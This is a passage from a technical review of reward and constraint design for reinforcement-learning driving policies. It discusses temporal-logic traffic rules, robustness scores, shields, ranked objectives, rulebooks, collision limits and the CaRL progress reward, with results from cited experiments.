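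The result depends heavily on the assumed values. At 20 metres per second, the required gap is 7 metres with these settings, compared with 40.7 metres under the full RSS formula with the more cautious settings used earlier.

### How often human drivers comply

Maierhofer and colleagues checked their rules against drone recordings of more than 2,500 vehicles on German motorways, each lasting several seconds:

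| Rule | Vehicles that complied |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 62.9% |
| Keep to the speed limits | 77.9% |
| Don't brake abruptly without reason | 94.9% |
| Don't drive faster than traffic to the left | 99.2% |
| Don't impede the traffic flow | 99.8% |
| Don't stop, turn or reverse; leave an emergency lane | 100% |
| All of these | 36.6% |

The individual violation rates add up to 65.3 per cent, and 63.4 per cent of vehicles broke at least one rule, so at most 2 per cent broke more than one. The drivers who followed too closely were therefore rarely speeding as well. The perfect scores mean little because nobody in the recordings stopped, turned round or had to form an emergency lane.

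*Formalization of Intersection Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic* (Maierhofer, Moosbrugger and Althoff, 2022) includes a stop-sign rule that requires vehicles to stand still for three seconds before the line. About 90 per cent of the vehicles recorded at two German junctions complied, but most of them never passed the stop sign. If a fifth of the vehicles had faced the sign, for example, about half of those would have broken the rule. The violators typically rolled through slowly, and some stopped on the line or just past it.

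A policy that learned to copy the motorway drivers faithfully would often follow too closely, even by a standard that assumes a reaction time of 0.3 seconds.

### The robustness score

Like a pass-or-fail check on time-to-collision, a true-or-false verdict doesn't distinguish a narrow miss from a wide one. Signal temporal logic therefore also has a robustness score, the margin by which a car meets or breaks a rule. A positive score means the car obeyed, and a negative one means it didn't. The score follows the structure of the formula:

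| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| gap > d | gap − d |
| not A | minus the score of A |
| A and B | the lower of the two scores |
| A or B | the higher of the two scores |
| always A | the lowest score of A over the period |
| eventually A | the highest score of A over the period |
| if A, then B | the higher of B's score and minus A's score |

For "A until B", the value of each moment at which B could occur is the lower of B's score at that moment and A's lowest score up to then. The highest of these values is the formula's score.

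Suppose a vehicle travelling at a steady 28 metres per second cuts in 10 metres ahead of a faster car, which slows down to let the gap grow:

| Time since cut-in | Car's speed | Gap | Safe distance | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m/s | 10.0 m | 16.7 m | −6.7 m |
| 1 s | 28 m/s | 9.0 m | 10.3 m | −1.3 m |
| 2 s | 26 m/s | 10.0 m | 4.3 m | 5.7 m |
| 3 s | 26 m/s | 12.0 m | 4.3 m | 7.7 m |
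| 4 s | 27 m/s | 13.5 m | 7.2 m | 6.3 m |
| 5 s | 28 m/s | 14.0 m | 10.3 m | 3.7 m |

If the rule had no exemption for cut-ins, this drive's score would be its lowest margin, −6.7. The actual rule counts only the margins at 4 and 5 seconds, so the score is 3.7 and the car has obeyed the law.

A designer could give the car 3.7 points at the end of the drive, but the car would then get no feedback along the way. Rewarding the car with the current margin at every step gives earlier feedback, but it changes what the score measures, because the return adds the margins up. A car can then follow 5 metres too closely and make up for it later by leaving 5 metres more than it needs. It also gains a point for each extra metre it drops back. Capping the margin at zero prevents both, but then a car that never sets off gets the best possible score.

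### Rules as a reward

Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, used robustness scores to help a motorway planner that plans only two seconds ahead. Such a planner may start to overtake a long lorry and detect a no-overtaking sign too late to comply. They trained a network to predict future reward from robustness, and the planner favoured paths leading to states with high predicted reward.

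The reward function needed a term for progress because the predicted reward otherwise fell as the car approached its destination and had fewer steps left to earn reward. Each rule's robustness had a weight of 10 and progress had a weight of 8, so a designer still had to choose how much obeying the law counted relative to making progress.

In a test with a no-overtaking sign, the trained network began to assign lower values to positions in the left lane about 70 metres before the sign, compared with 50 metres for a planner that only checked the rule directly. At 25 metres per second, a car covers the extra 20 metres or so in less than a second. The network also received the distance to signs up to 100 metres away, while the other planner's detection range was 50 metres, so the earlier response may come partly from better information. Huang and colleagues published maps of these values but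 no violation rates, so it is unclear whether the car broke the law less often.

*Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (Dagda, Asodia and colleagues, 2026) does report violation rates. It encodes three parts of the UK Highway Code, on safe speed, following distance and giving way, as formulas without temporal operators. A program instead projects each candidate action a short time ahead and checks the result. Each rule gives 1 point if the car obeys it, −1 if it doesn't and 0 if it doesn't apply. The reward averages the scores of the applicable rules, adds a small bonus for compliance and deducts points for departing from an expert's action.

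They started with a model trained to imitate the expert and tested it on about 3,600 images from CARLA. Training with the rule reward raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9 to 97.6 per cent in the best version. Despite its high overall score, the imitating model broke the give-way rule every time it applied, while the best version never broke it. Compliance with the speed rule on icy roads rose from 43.6 to 100 per cent, but the following-distance score improved only from 0.75 to about 0.80 on a scale from −1 to 1.

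The model's actions also moved closer to the expert's, with the average steering error falling from 18.7 to 5.4 per cent. But the team tested short predictions from recorded images without letting the model drive, so the results don't include routes completed or collisions. On straight roads, the best version braked in 38.7 per cent of its decisions and accelerated in 4 per cent, compared with about 30 and 10 per cent for two other versions trained on the same reward. This may mean that it is more careful or that it is too slow. The give-way check looks only for deceleration, so a car that slowed a little but still drove across in front of a pedestrian would apparently pass.

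### Rules as a constraint during training

A constraint sets a limit on violations instead of giving them a fixed price. Training maximizes

J_R subject to J_C ≤ d

where J_R is the expected reward, J_C the expected cost of violations and d the limit. The algorithm deducts λ times the violation cost from the reward, and after each round of training it updates

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_C − d))

where α is a small step size. If the limit is 0.1 and the policy's cost is 0.3, λ rises and violations become more expensive. If the cost falls below 0.1, λ shrinks and the policy can concentrate on driving.

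Zhang and colleagues combined this method with temporal logic and trained cars in CARLA with three random seeds. These are some of their results, with the spread between runs:

| Method | Collision rate | Share of route completed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 1.3% ± 0.8 |
| Override that brakes hard | 0.408 ± 0.058 | 1.0% ± 1.2 |
| Shield that blocks unsafe actions | 0.267 ± 0.056 | 7.2% ± 3.6 |
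| Temporal-logic constraint, strict limit | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 7.7% ± 10.7 |
| Temporal-logic constraint, relaxed limit | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 23.6% ± 3.7 |
| Collision-only constraint, loosest version | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 26.9% ± 29.7 |

The constrained policies collided less than ordinary PPO on average, but the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. The collision-only version, which uses no temporal logic, did about as well as the relaxed temporal-logic version, although its results varied enormously. The strict version's average violation cost was 0.25, above its limit of 0.02.

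None of these cars learned to drive competently. Even the best completed only about a quarter of its route, and another method in the comparison produced a car that hardly moved. The cars trained for 100,000 steps, while the CaRL planner learned from 300 million samples. Zhang and colleagues define violation rates per time step, which would mean that the ordinary PPO car collided about every fourth step. The figures are therefore more reliable for comparing methods than as absolute rates.

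The CARLA experiment tested the importance of individual rules by removing those against colliding, leaving the road and crossing lane markings. All three concern single moments, so the experiment provides little evidence about rules that depend on a sequence of events.

### Rules as a monitor

A monitor, or shield, checks each action before the car carries it out and replaces it if it is unlawful. In *EvoPlan* (2026), a vision-language model chooses about once a second whether to accelerate, coast, brake or make an emergency stop. A shield checks each choice against rules that a program extracted from nuPlan driving data. The rules cover red lights, distance, time-to-collision and speed.

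A shield doesn't need a weight for trading progress against violations, because it blocks unlawful actions however much progress they would bring. Althoff, Maierhofer and colleagues argue in *No More Traffic Tickets* that an automated vehicle can ensure its own compliance unless other road users break the rules. This depends on the shield having an accurate model of how the car and other road users can move, and on a lawful action being available when the shield steps in.

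In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the shielded car collided as often as the ordinary one, and the hard-braking override made collisions more frequent. They attribute the second result to sudden stops that left the car stuck. Both methods were baselines for testing their own, so a team that specializes in shields might well get better results. They also point out that blocking actions during training can restrict exploration, so the policy learns less about the situations where it most needs practice.

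Delayed information makes a shield more cautious. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield in CARLA that has to prevent a collision at a junction no matter how the other car brakes or accelerates. As the delay in observing that car grew, the shield intervened earlier and for longer. If the other car can speed up or slow down by 3 metres per second squared, its possible positions span 3 metres after one second and 12 metres after two. The shield must keep its own car clear of that whole stretch of road, even though the other driver usually drives normally.

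### Rules that a parked car obeys

Most traffic rules have the form "if A, then B", and a car satisfies such a rule whenever A is false. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. A car parked in a garage never passes a stop sign, follows too closely or runs a red light, so a reward for compliance alone favours leaving it there.

Dagda and colleagues partly avoid this by giving no points for rules that don't apply. But a car stopped in traffic at a safe distance from the vehicle ahead still earns full points for speed and following distance. Only their penalty for departing from the expert's actions creates an incentive to move.

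The motorway rules of Maierhofer and colleagues ban stopping without cause and impeding traffic, so a car parked in a motorway lane would break them. But the ban on impeding traffic is lenient, and allows a car with nobody in front to drive at 80 km/h on a road without a speed limit. Adding "eventually reach the destination" doesn't by itself ensure timely progress, because a parked car could still set off later. The formula needs a deadline, or a penalty that continues until the car arrives, which is how Zhang and colleagues treat such goals.

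### The worst moment hides the rest

The robustness of an "always" rule depends only on its lowest margin. In the cut-in example without the exemption, a car that is 6.7 metres too close for a moment gets −6.7, the same as one that stays that close for the whole drive. Once a car has followed too closely, doing so again doesn't lower its robustness unless it falls even further short of the required distance.

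The same problem arises between rules, where which violation counts can depend on the units. Suppose a car is 2 metres too close and 5 km/h over the speed limit. With speed in metres per second, the scores are −2 and −1.4, so only the distance violation counts. If speed is in km/h instead, its score becomes −5 and only the speeding counts. Designers have to put the margins on a common scale, which again means choosing weights.

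*Trajectory Planning with Signal Temporal Logic Costs using Deterministic Path Integral Optimization* (2025) cites two alternatives to the minimum, a smooth approximation and arithmetic-geometric mean robustness. The second averages any shortfalls, so the drive in the table would score −1.3 without the exemption, while a car that stayed 6.7 metres too close throughout would still score −6.7.

### Rewards that depend on the past

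Suppose two cars cross a stop line at 2 metres per second, but only one has stopped first. If the policy's input describes only the present, the input is the same in both cases while the rewards differ, so the policy can't learn that stopping made the difference.

The usual remedy is to add a small memory called an automaton, which moves between states such as "has not stopped", "is waiting" and "has stopped". Zhang and colleagues give the automaton's current state to the policy as an input. In a simpler test with coloured zones that the agent had to visit or avoid in order, a constrained policy without this memory earned the highest reward of all the methods but had a violation cost of 57.

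Reward machines use the same idea and attach a different reward to each state or change of state. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) combines reward machines with formulas such as "a car is in front and too close" in a simple highway simulator, and *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) develops the same combination.

### Conflicting rules, vague laws and uncertain facts

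When another vehicle cuts in, a car may have to brake hard to restore a safe distance, although another rule forbids abrupt braking. Maierhofer and colleagues resolve this conflict with an exception that permits hard braking when the gap is too small. Writing an exception for every conflict would take a very long time, so Huang and colleagues rank their rules, with safe distance at the top. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) found no comprehensive set of formalized traffic rules in the literature.

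The law is also deliberately vague. Maierhofer and colleagues explain that courts need room to decide cases with incomplete evidence, whereas a formula needs exact numbers in advance. In their motorway rules, braking without a vehicle ahead is "abrupt" if it exceeds 2 metres per second squared, and a speed is "slightly higher" if the difference is less than 20 km/h.

Such choices can produce odd results. The stop-sign formula counts a stop only if the car stands less than 1 metre from the line, so a driver who waits three seconds 1.5 metres back and then drives on has broken the rule as written. Raising the reaction time in the safe-distance formula from 0.3 seconds to 1 second would increase the required gap at 108 km/h from 11 to 32 metres, and many more of the recorded drivers would break the rule. Lawyers can check the plain-language version of a rule, but the numbers in its formula also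 need checking.

Even a perfect formula applies only to what the car perceives. Dagda and colleagues use a vision-language model to identify pedestrians, crossings and road conditions in both training and testing. If that model fails to detect a pedestrian, the give-way rule doesn't apply, so the car loses no points in training and the test records no violation. The perfect give-way score therefore covers only the pedestrians the model detected.

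## Priorities and constraints in place of weights

Designers who write traffic rules as formulas usually still add the results to the other reward terms, as Huang and colleagues did. The standard criticism of such sums is that enough reward for speed or comfort can offset any finite collision penalty, so a larger penalty only raises the amount needed.

Capping the other reward terms only partly solves the problem. If a collision loses 1,000 points and a drive can gain at most 500 from speed and comfort combined, a drive with a collision always scores worse than a safe one. But a 10 per cent chance of a collision lowers the expected return by only 100 points, so the car would accept that risk for 150 points of extra speed. With any finite penalty, the car would still accept some risk of collision in exchange for a gain in speed or comfort.

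One alternative is to rank the objectives, so that speed matters only when the options are equally safe. Another is to set a maximum collision rate and let the car make as much progress as it can within that limit.

### Ranked objectives and their tolerances

In a strict ranking, a lower objective only breaks ties, as the second letter of a word does in alphabetical order. Such a ranking is therefore known as lexicographic. Li and Czarnecki (2018), in *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a car this way in the traffic simulator SUMO. For each objective i, the software learns a value Qᵢ(s, a), the return it expects on that objective after taking action a in situation s. It starts with the top objective and keeps every action that satisfies

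Qᵢ(s, a) ≥ (highest Qᵢ among the remaining actions) − tolerance

Then it applies the next objective to the actions that are left.

Without the tolerance, the top objective alone would determine nearly every decision. Two learned values are almost never exactly equal, so the agent would choose the action rated safest, however small the margin. That margin could easily be an error, since Li and Czarnecki report that learned values are very inaccurate in practice.

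Suppose a parked van blocks the lane, and the car can get past only by crossing the centre line. The safety value here is minus the probability of a collision:

| Manoeuvre | Safety | Traffic rules | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop behind the van | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass slowly | −0.012 | −0.1 | 6 |
| Pass at full speed | −0.050 | −0.1 | 10 |

With no tolerance, the car stops, because stopping is safer by 0.002. With a tolerance of 0.01 for safety and 0.2 for rules, stopping and passing slowly both remain options, and the car passes slowly because that makes more progress. If the safety tolerance is 0.05, the car passes at full speed.

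Li and Czarnecki used a tolerance of 0.2 for safety during training, then adjusted it by hand before testing. Their safety objective deducts 1 point for a collision, or when time-to-collision is below 3 seconds and falling. The tolerance applies to each decision, so small losses can add up. Their method guarantees only that the total loss stays below the tolerance divided by 1 − γ. At γ = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.2, this limit is 20 points, which is 20 times the deduction for a collision.

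Their car had to cross or turn at a junction of a major and a minor road. Its objectives, in order, were valid lane changes, safety, traffic rules, and comfort and speed. Over 1,000 random episodes, the violation rates were:

| Training | Collisions | Failures to yield | Wrong lane for turning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 32.9% | 8.5% | 16.4% |
| Ranked objectives | 10.9% | 0.9% | 7.6% |
| Ranked, with a separate safety value for each nearby vehicle | 3.6% | 1.0% | 2.4% |

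The fairest comparison is between the first two rows, because the third also changes the network. Li and Czarnecki tried other weights for the sum, but the results were not significantly better. Part of the gap may come from hand-written rules, which handled two of the four objectives in the ranked versions. Even the best car crashed about once in 28 episodes. *Navigation In Urban Environments Amongst Pedestrians Using Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) later applied the method to driving among pedestrians in CARLA. *LexiSafe* (2026) adapts strict ranking to learning from recorded data and also ranks the safety costs against each other.

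### Rulebooks and unranked rules

A strict ranking forces designers to order every pair of objectives, including pairs on which they have no settled view. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues at the self-driving company nuTonomy let designers leave some pairs unranked. A rule is a function that measures how badly a drive violates some requirement, with zero for full compliance. A rulebook is a set of rules with a partial order of priority. Drive x is at least as good as drive y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x does better on some higher-ranked rule.

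Their example is a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible paths:

| Path | Blocked | Leaves the lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

The rulebook ranks avoiding blockage first and path length last, with lane keeping and clearance in between and unranked relative to each other. Path a is the worst because it is the only one blocked, and c beats d because it is shorter. But b and c are incomparable, since b is better on lane keeping and c on clearance. The car's designer can settle this later by ranking clearance above lane keeping, which makes c the best path, or the reverse, which makes b the best. nuTonomy's planner produced the corresponding paths in both cases.

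Designers can add rules of equal rank together with weights, unlike unranked rules. Censi and colleagues did this for a lane change near a junction, adding a penalty for changing lanes late to a constant times a penalty for turning away from the lane direction. Changing the constant changed the path. A rulebook can therefore still contain weights, but only between rules of the same rank.

Strict priority can also result in a faster collision. In another of their tests, two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and a collision was unavoidable. When the rulebook treated all collisions alike, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and had the faster impact, because no reduction in impact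 speed could justify a collision that was its own fault.

Computing a ranking may still involve weights. *Lexicographic Descent* (2024) approximates a full ranking with a combined score whose parameter grows as the optimiser runs. In 117 of 150 driving scenarios, its method tied with one that handles the rules one after another.

### A limit on collisions

The constrained reinforcement learning that Zhang and colleagues used for traffic rules can also limit collisions. With J_R as the expected reward for progress, J_C as the expected number of collisions per drive and d as the limit, the algorithm maximizes

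J_R − λ(J_C − d)

The Lagrange multiplier λ works like a collision weight that training raises when J_C exceeds d and lowers when J_C is below d.

Suppose a car can drive in three ways and the limit is 3 collisions per 1,000 drives:

| Driving | Collisions per 1,000 drives | Progress per drive |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1 | 900 m |
| Normal | 3 | 960 m |
| Fast | 10 | 1,000 m |

Training starts with λ = 0, so fast driving scores highest, but it exceeds the limit by 0.007 collisions per drive. If each round adds 100,000 times the excess to λ, then λ grows by 700 per round and reaches 6,300 after nine rounds. Normal driving now scores 960 − 6,300 × 0.003 = 941 and fast driving scores 937, leaving out λd, which is the same for every policy. The car switches to normal driving, its collision rate matches the limit, and λ stops changing.

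A designer who set the weight directly would have needed a value between about 5,700 and 30,000 to get the same result. That range changes with the traffic and with how well the policy drives, neither of which the designer knows in advance, while the limit can stay the same.

If the limit is 2 collisions per 1,000 drives, between the rates for cautious and normal driving, λ climbs past 30,000 and the car becomes cautious. This brings the collision rate below the limit, so λ falls until normal driving returns, and the cycle repeats. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a comparison of such methods for driving, found that adjusting the multiplier made learning oscillate. Results also depended on the multiplier's starting value and learning rate. Even so, these methods led to much less unsafe driving than methods that correct unsafe actions one at a time.

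Very strict limits also make λ unstable. If the limit is one collision per million drives and each round contains 10,000 drives, most rounds record no collisions and λ drifts down. A single collision then produces a measured rate 100 times the limit, and λ jumps.

### Experiments with limits

Many of these experiments use a simulator introduced in *MetaDrive* (2021). The simulator can record a cost of 1 for a crash and let the car continue. *SafeDreamer* (2023) reports that a constrained car reached its destination in all ten tests with an average cost of 2.2. A car trained using PPO with costs subtracted from its reward arrived 72 per cent of the time with a cost of 14.1. The constrained car also learned a model of its surroundings, and both cars trained and tested on the same road, so the difference in results doesn't show how much the constraint contributed.

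*CRLLK* (2025) used separate limits for lane keeping and collisions, and tested the resulting policy in the real world as well as in simulation.

Setting a limit doesn't ensure that a policy meets it. When Zhang and colleagues varied the limit on violation costs in CARLA, the collision rate was higher at limits of 0.5 (0.395) and 0.001 (0.229) than at their strict limit of 0.02, though the variation between runs was large enough to explain much of this pattern. At the tightest limit, 0.001, the measured cost was 0.06, or 60 times the limit.

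### Ranking built into the learning algorithm

*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2026) combines priorities with distributional reinforcement learning, which predicts a range of possible returns for each action instead of only the average. Their 2025 reward turned a priority order into weights, but the new method, Pr-IQN, keeps the objectives separate and ranks them in the order safety (avoiding collisions and staying on the road), risk, lane keeping, progress and comfort.

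The network encodes the camera image and lidar scan once, then estimates returns separately for each objective. For every action, it predicts quantiles, such as the return in a bad, middling or good case. The software normalizes these numbers and builds an ideal profile from the best value that any action achieves at each quantile. An action's score is minus its average distance from that profile. With invented numbers for two actions:

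| Action | Bad case | Middle case | Good case | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for a gap | −0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.07 |
| Cut in | −1.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.33 |
| Ideal profile | −0.8 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |

The scores differ by 0.27. If the tolerance is 0.2, waiting dominates and cutting in drops out. If it is 0.4, the two actions count as equally good and the choice passes to the next objective. A lower objective can't reverse a decision made higher up, and at least one action always survives. During training, the estimate of future return for each objective uses only the actions that survive at that level. When driving, the car picks at random from the final set.

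The formula reduces to a comparison of averages, although Abouelazm and colleagues present it as a comparison of whole distributions. No action can exceed the ideal profile at any quantile, so the difference between two scores always equals the difference between the actions' average normalized returns, here 0.13 and −0.13. A rare disaster therefore affects the comparison only by lowering an action's average.

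The CARLA set-up was much like the one for their 2025 reward, again at junctions without traffic lights. They tested the cars on one T-junction and two four-way junctions that were not in the training set. They trained each version with three random seeds and evaluated every policy three times.

The main baseline was IQN, a standard distributional method trained on the weighted sum. A second baseline gave IQN as many output heads as Pr-IQN, to check whether extra capacity explained the gains. A third learned each objective separately but averaged the values to choose an action. These are the average results at three traffic densities:

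| Method | Success at 0.5 / 0.75 / 1.0 | Collisions at 0.5 / 0.75 / 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| IQN | 73.7 / 51.3 / 43.4% | 24.8 / 47.2 / 53.8% |
| IQN with more heads | 70.4 / 53.2 / 49.8% | 27.2 / 45.1 / 48.5% |
| Separate values, averaged | 59.4 / 37.4 / 39.1% | 40.3 / 61.7 / 60.4% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.4 | 76.3 / 58.0 / 45.5% | 21.7 / 40.3 / 51.2% |
| Pr-IQN, tolerance 0.2 | 81.6 / 67.9 / 63.7% | 17.5 / 31.4 / 35.3% |
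| Tolerance 0.2, ranking used only when driving | 81.6 / 64.6 / 61.2% | 13.6 / 27.7 / 33.5% |

With a tolerance of 0.2, Pr-IQN's success rate was about 8, 17 and 20 percentage points higher than IQN's. The baseline with more heads did much worse than Pr-IQN, so extra capacity doesn't explain the improvement. At the highest density, however, a tolerance of 0.4 removed nearly all of the advantage.

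The last row shows that using the ranking during training raised the collision rate at every density, which is awkward for a method that puts safety first. It reduced road departures, but collisions and departures combined were still slightly more frequent. The share of cars that finished the route rose, because a few per cent of the cars trained without the ranking did not crash, leave the road or finish. These differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

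Leaving risk and lane keeping unranked gave success rates of 79.7, 63.0 and 64.2 per cent at the three densities, about the same as the full ranking. Comparing actions by their worst outcomes did much worse. At the lowest density and a tolerance of 0.4, it gave 51.8 per cent success, against 76.3 per cent for the standard comparison. Even the best versions crashed on at least a quarter of drives at the two higher densities, although the specification ranked safety first.

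### Absolute safety and the parked car

If avoiding collisions has absolute priority, a parked car ranks above any moving car, because driving always carries some risk. Abouelazm and colleagues acknowledge that strict ranking can keep a car from moving, since a negligible gain in clearance may outrank a large gain in progress.

The usual reply is to define an acceptable risk. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty*, replaces each rule's violation with

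max(risk − threshold, 0)

so that all options below the threshold count as equally good and lower rules decide between them. In the paper's example, a car travelling at 15 metres per second approaches pedestrians on the pavement 25 metres ahead. Collision avoidance ranks first, then lane keeping, then traffic flow and comfort, which are unranked:

| Option | Chance of hitting someone | Impact speed | Lower rules violated |
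|---|---|---|---|
| Keep going | 0.1% | 15 m/s | None |
| Slow gently | 1% | 13.2 m/s | Traffic flow |
| Brake to a stop | 0 | – | Traffic flow and comfort |
| Keep going, 1 m out of lane | 0 | – | Lane keeping |

Slowing gently is the option most likely to end in a collision, because some pedestrians take it as an invitation to cross. If the car may accept a 0.1 per cent chance of a collision, its best choice is to keep going. With a stricter limit, it should stop, or move over if the lane-keeping threshold allows a deviation of 1 metre.

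The threshold allows the car to move, but it also sets how dangerous the car may be. A car that passed 1,000 such groups and accepted the 0.1 per cent risk each time would hit one person on average. The 0.1 per cent threshold is an illustration, but a real designer would have to choose one too. If the threshold is lower than the risk of every available way of driving, the ranking goes back to minimizing risk and the car stays parked.

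A constraint handles the parked car better in principle. Once the collision rate is below the limit, lowering it further adds no reward, so the car gains by driving. But training can still fail. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested constrained and unconstrained policies on a simulated racetrack. None completed any of the seven stages in 1,000 episodes, and the policies with lower costs had mostly just moved less.

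### Averages and rare disasters

A limit on an average says little about the worst drives. If the average cost may be 25 per drive, a quarter of all drives can cost 100 each, provided that the others cost nothing. Tetteh and Fleming trained cars in MetaDrive with exactly this limit and counted how many episodes exceeded it:

| Setting | Cost above 25 | Cost above 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 18.0% | 14.0% |
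| Medium | 32.8% | 26.0% |
| Hard | 39.2% | 31.6% |

On the medium and hard settings, so many episodes had a cost above 100 that the average must have exceeded the limit of 25. The easy setting raises a greater concern about the method itself, because the policy could have met the limit on average even though one episode in seven had a cost more than four times the limit.

Another experiment added a reward from CLIP, the image-and-text model, for scenes that matched descriptions of good driving. This cut the share of very high-cost episodes to 19.4 per cent on the hard setting but raised it to 32.7 per cent on the easy one. Part of the improvement may have come from cars doing less, since 28.6 per cent of episodes on the hard setting had no cost and hardly any reward, up from 5.2 per cent before the CLIP reward was added.

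Because the limit applies to an average, a car could also meet it by driving perfectly on motorways and dangerously near schools. *Long and Short-Term Constraints Driven Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that cars trained with only a long-term limit often got stuck in hazardous situations, and added a short-term limit. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026) describes another remedy, a multiplier λ(s) that varies with the situation, so that a collision can carry a higher penalty near a school.

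Designers can also limit conditional value at risk (CVaR), which at 99 per cent is the average cost of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. Value at risk at 99 per cent is the cost that 99 per cent of outcomes do not exceed. In the pedestrian example, where the cost is the square of the impact speed, the value at risk is zero both for keeping going and for slowing gently. The CVaR is 22.5 for keeping going and 175 for slowing gently, so only CVaR reflects the danger. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) uses CVaR for collisions, rear braking, headway and comfort in highway merging. Designers must still choose a threshold and what share of the worst outcomes to average.

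### Who sets the limits

Censi and colleagues accept that priorities are judgements and argue that engineers shouldn't make the important ones. They want national or global regulations to fix the rules and priorities for safety and liability after public debate, leaving manufacturers to settle the rest. They estimate that covering all the driving rules of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. The order may also have to change with the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026) gives the example of an ambulance on duty, for which progress may rank above keeping to the correct side of the road. It adjusts the order of rule groups to match human preferences between recorded drives.

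Proponents also argue that priorities make decisions easier to explain. Wongpiromsarn proves that if an optimal path does worse than another on one rule, it has a possible advantage on some rule that is not lower in priority. An engineer can name that rule to a regulator, but with a weighted sum would have only the total to show.

A collision limit is likewise easier to discuss in public than a penalty of 6,300 points, but it still implies a price for each collision. A team can get this price from the final multiplier and compare it with official values for injuries and deaths. The same limit will usually imply different prices in different towns, because avoiding a collision takes more delay on some streets than on others. An economist would object that an equal price everywhere could prevent more collisions for the same total delay. A regulator might still prefer the limit because it caps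 residents' risk at the same level in every town.

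## One progress reward with infractions that end the episode

The CaRL reward, which Jaeger and colleagues published in 2025, gives the car credit only for progress along the route, instead of handling safety and progress separately as rankings and limits do. Minor infractions reduce the reward for the distance driven, and serious ones end the episode, so the car can't earn any more.

### The formula

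The reward at each step is

r = RC × p₁ × p₂ × … − T

RC is the percentage of the route completed during the step, so a faultless drive earns 100 points. The factors p are soft penalties between 0 and 1. T is a terminal penalty of 1 point for a collision or running a red light, and 0 otherwise. The training routes in CARLA are 1 km long, so a car driving at 10 metres per second earns 0.1 points per step.

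| Behaviour | Factor |
|---|---|
| Driving on the sidewalk or in an oncoming lane | 0 |
| Straying from the lane centre, outside junctions | From 1 at the centre to 0 on the lane marking |
| Speeding | From 1 at the limit to 0 at 8 km/h above it |
| Being within a second of a collision at current speeds | 0.5 |
| Exceeding any of six comfort limits | From 0.92 for one to 0.5 for all six |

The last two factors stay in effect for 500 steps (50 seconds). Six events end the episode: a collision, leaving the road, running a red light, passing a stop sign without stopping, straying more than 30 metres from the route, and standing still for 90 seconds.

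A car that uses the oncoming lane for 30 metres to pass a parked van earns nothing for those metres, so it gives up 3 points but can still earn points on the rest of the route. If a broken-down lorry blocks the whole road, waiting earns 0 and driving into the lorry loses 1 point. Waiting therefore never becomes worse than crashing, whereas it can if the reward deducts points for every second of delay.

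Jaeger and colleagues base the design on three principles. The total reward is finite, which rules out loopholes such as collecting points at traffic lights indefinitely. The reward specifies what the car should achieve, not how, so no hand-written planner sets a target speed. The drive with the highest possible reward also gets the best possible benchmark score.

The lane-centre factor is an exception to the second principle. Jaeger and colleagues included it because without it the car learned to drive but ignored lanes. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, moving 1 metre off centre for three seconds to give a cyclist room loses about 1.7 points. With the discount factor of 0.99 used in training, the move is worthwhile only if it lowers the crash risk by roughly 14 percentage points.

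### Larger batches and more data

To compare this reward with the composite Roach reward, Jaeger and colleagues trained five policies for each combination of reward and batch size and tested each policy three times. These are the driving scores, with the spread between training runs:

| Reward | 256 samples per gradient step | 1,024 samples per gradient step |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 ± 7 | 2 ± 2 |
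| CaRL | 21 ± 11 | 38 ± 3 |

With the larger batches, the policy trained on the Roach reward ended up not driving at all on many routes. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that larger batches smooth out the random variation that would otherwise help training escape such a local optimum. But quadrupling the batch size also left about a quarter as many updates for the same 10 million samples. By the end of training, the policy had begun to accelerate but had not learned to steer, so it may have been learning slowly rather than permanently stuck. The policy trained on the CaRL reward did better with the same number of updates, so the CaRL reward was still easier to optimize at that batch size.

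Large batches let many simulators collect data in parallel, so the final CaRL policy could learn from its 300 million samples, with 16,384 per gradient step, in a week on eight graphics processors. The same design had scored only 31 with 10 million samples and batches of 1,024. Jaeger and colleagues compared the final policy with other planners on the same 36 routes:

| Planner | Approach | Driving score | Route completed | Vehicle collision rate |
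|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Lite | Hand-written rules | 73 | 100% | 0.18 |
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 64 | 82% | 0.36 |
| PlanT | Imitation of PDM-Lite | 62 | 96% | 0.43 |
| Roach | Reinforcement learning | 22 | 77% | 2.42 |
| Think2Drive | Reinforcement learning in a learned simulator | 7 | 39% | 2.55 |

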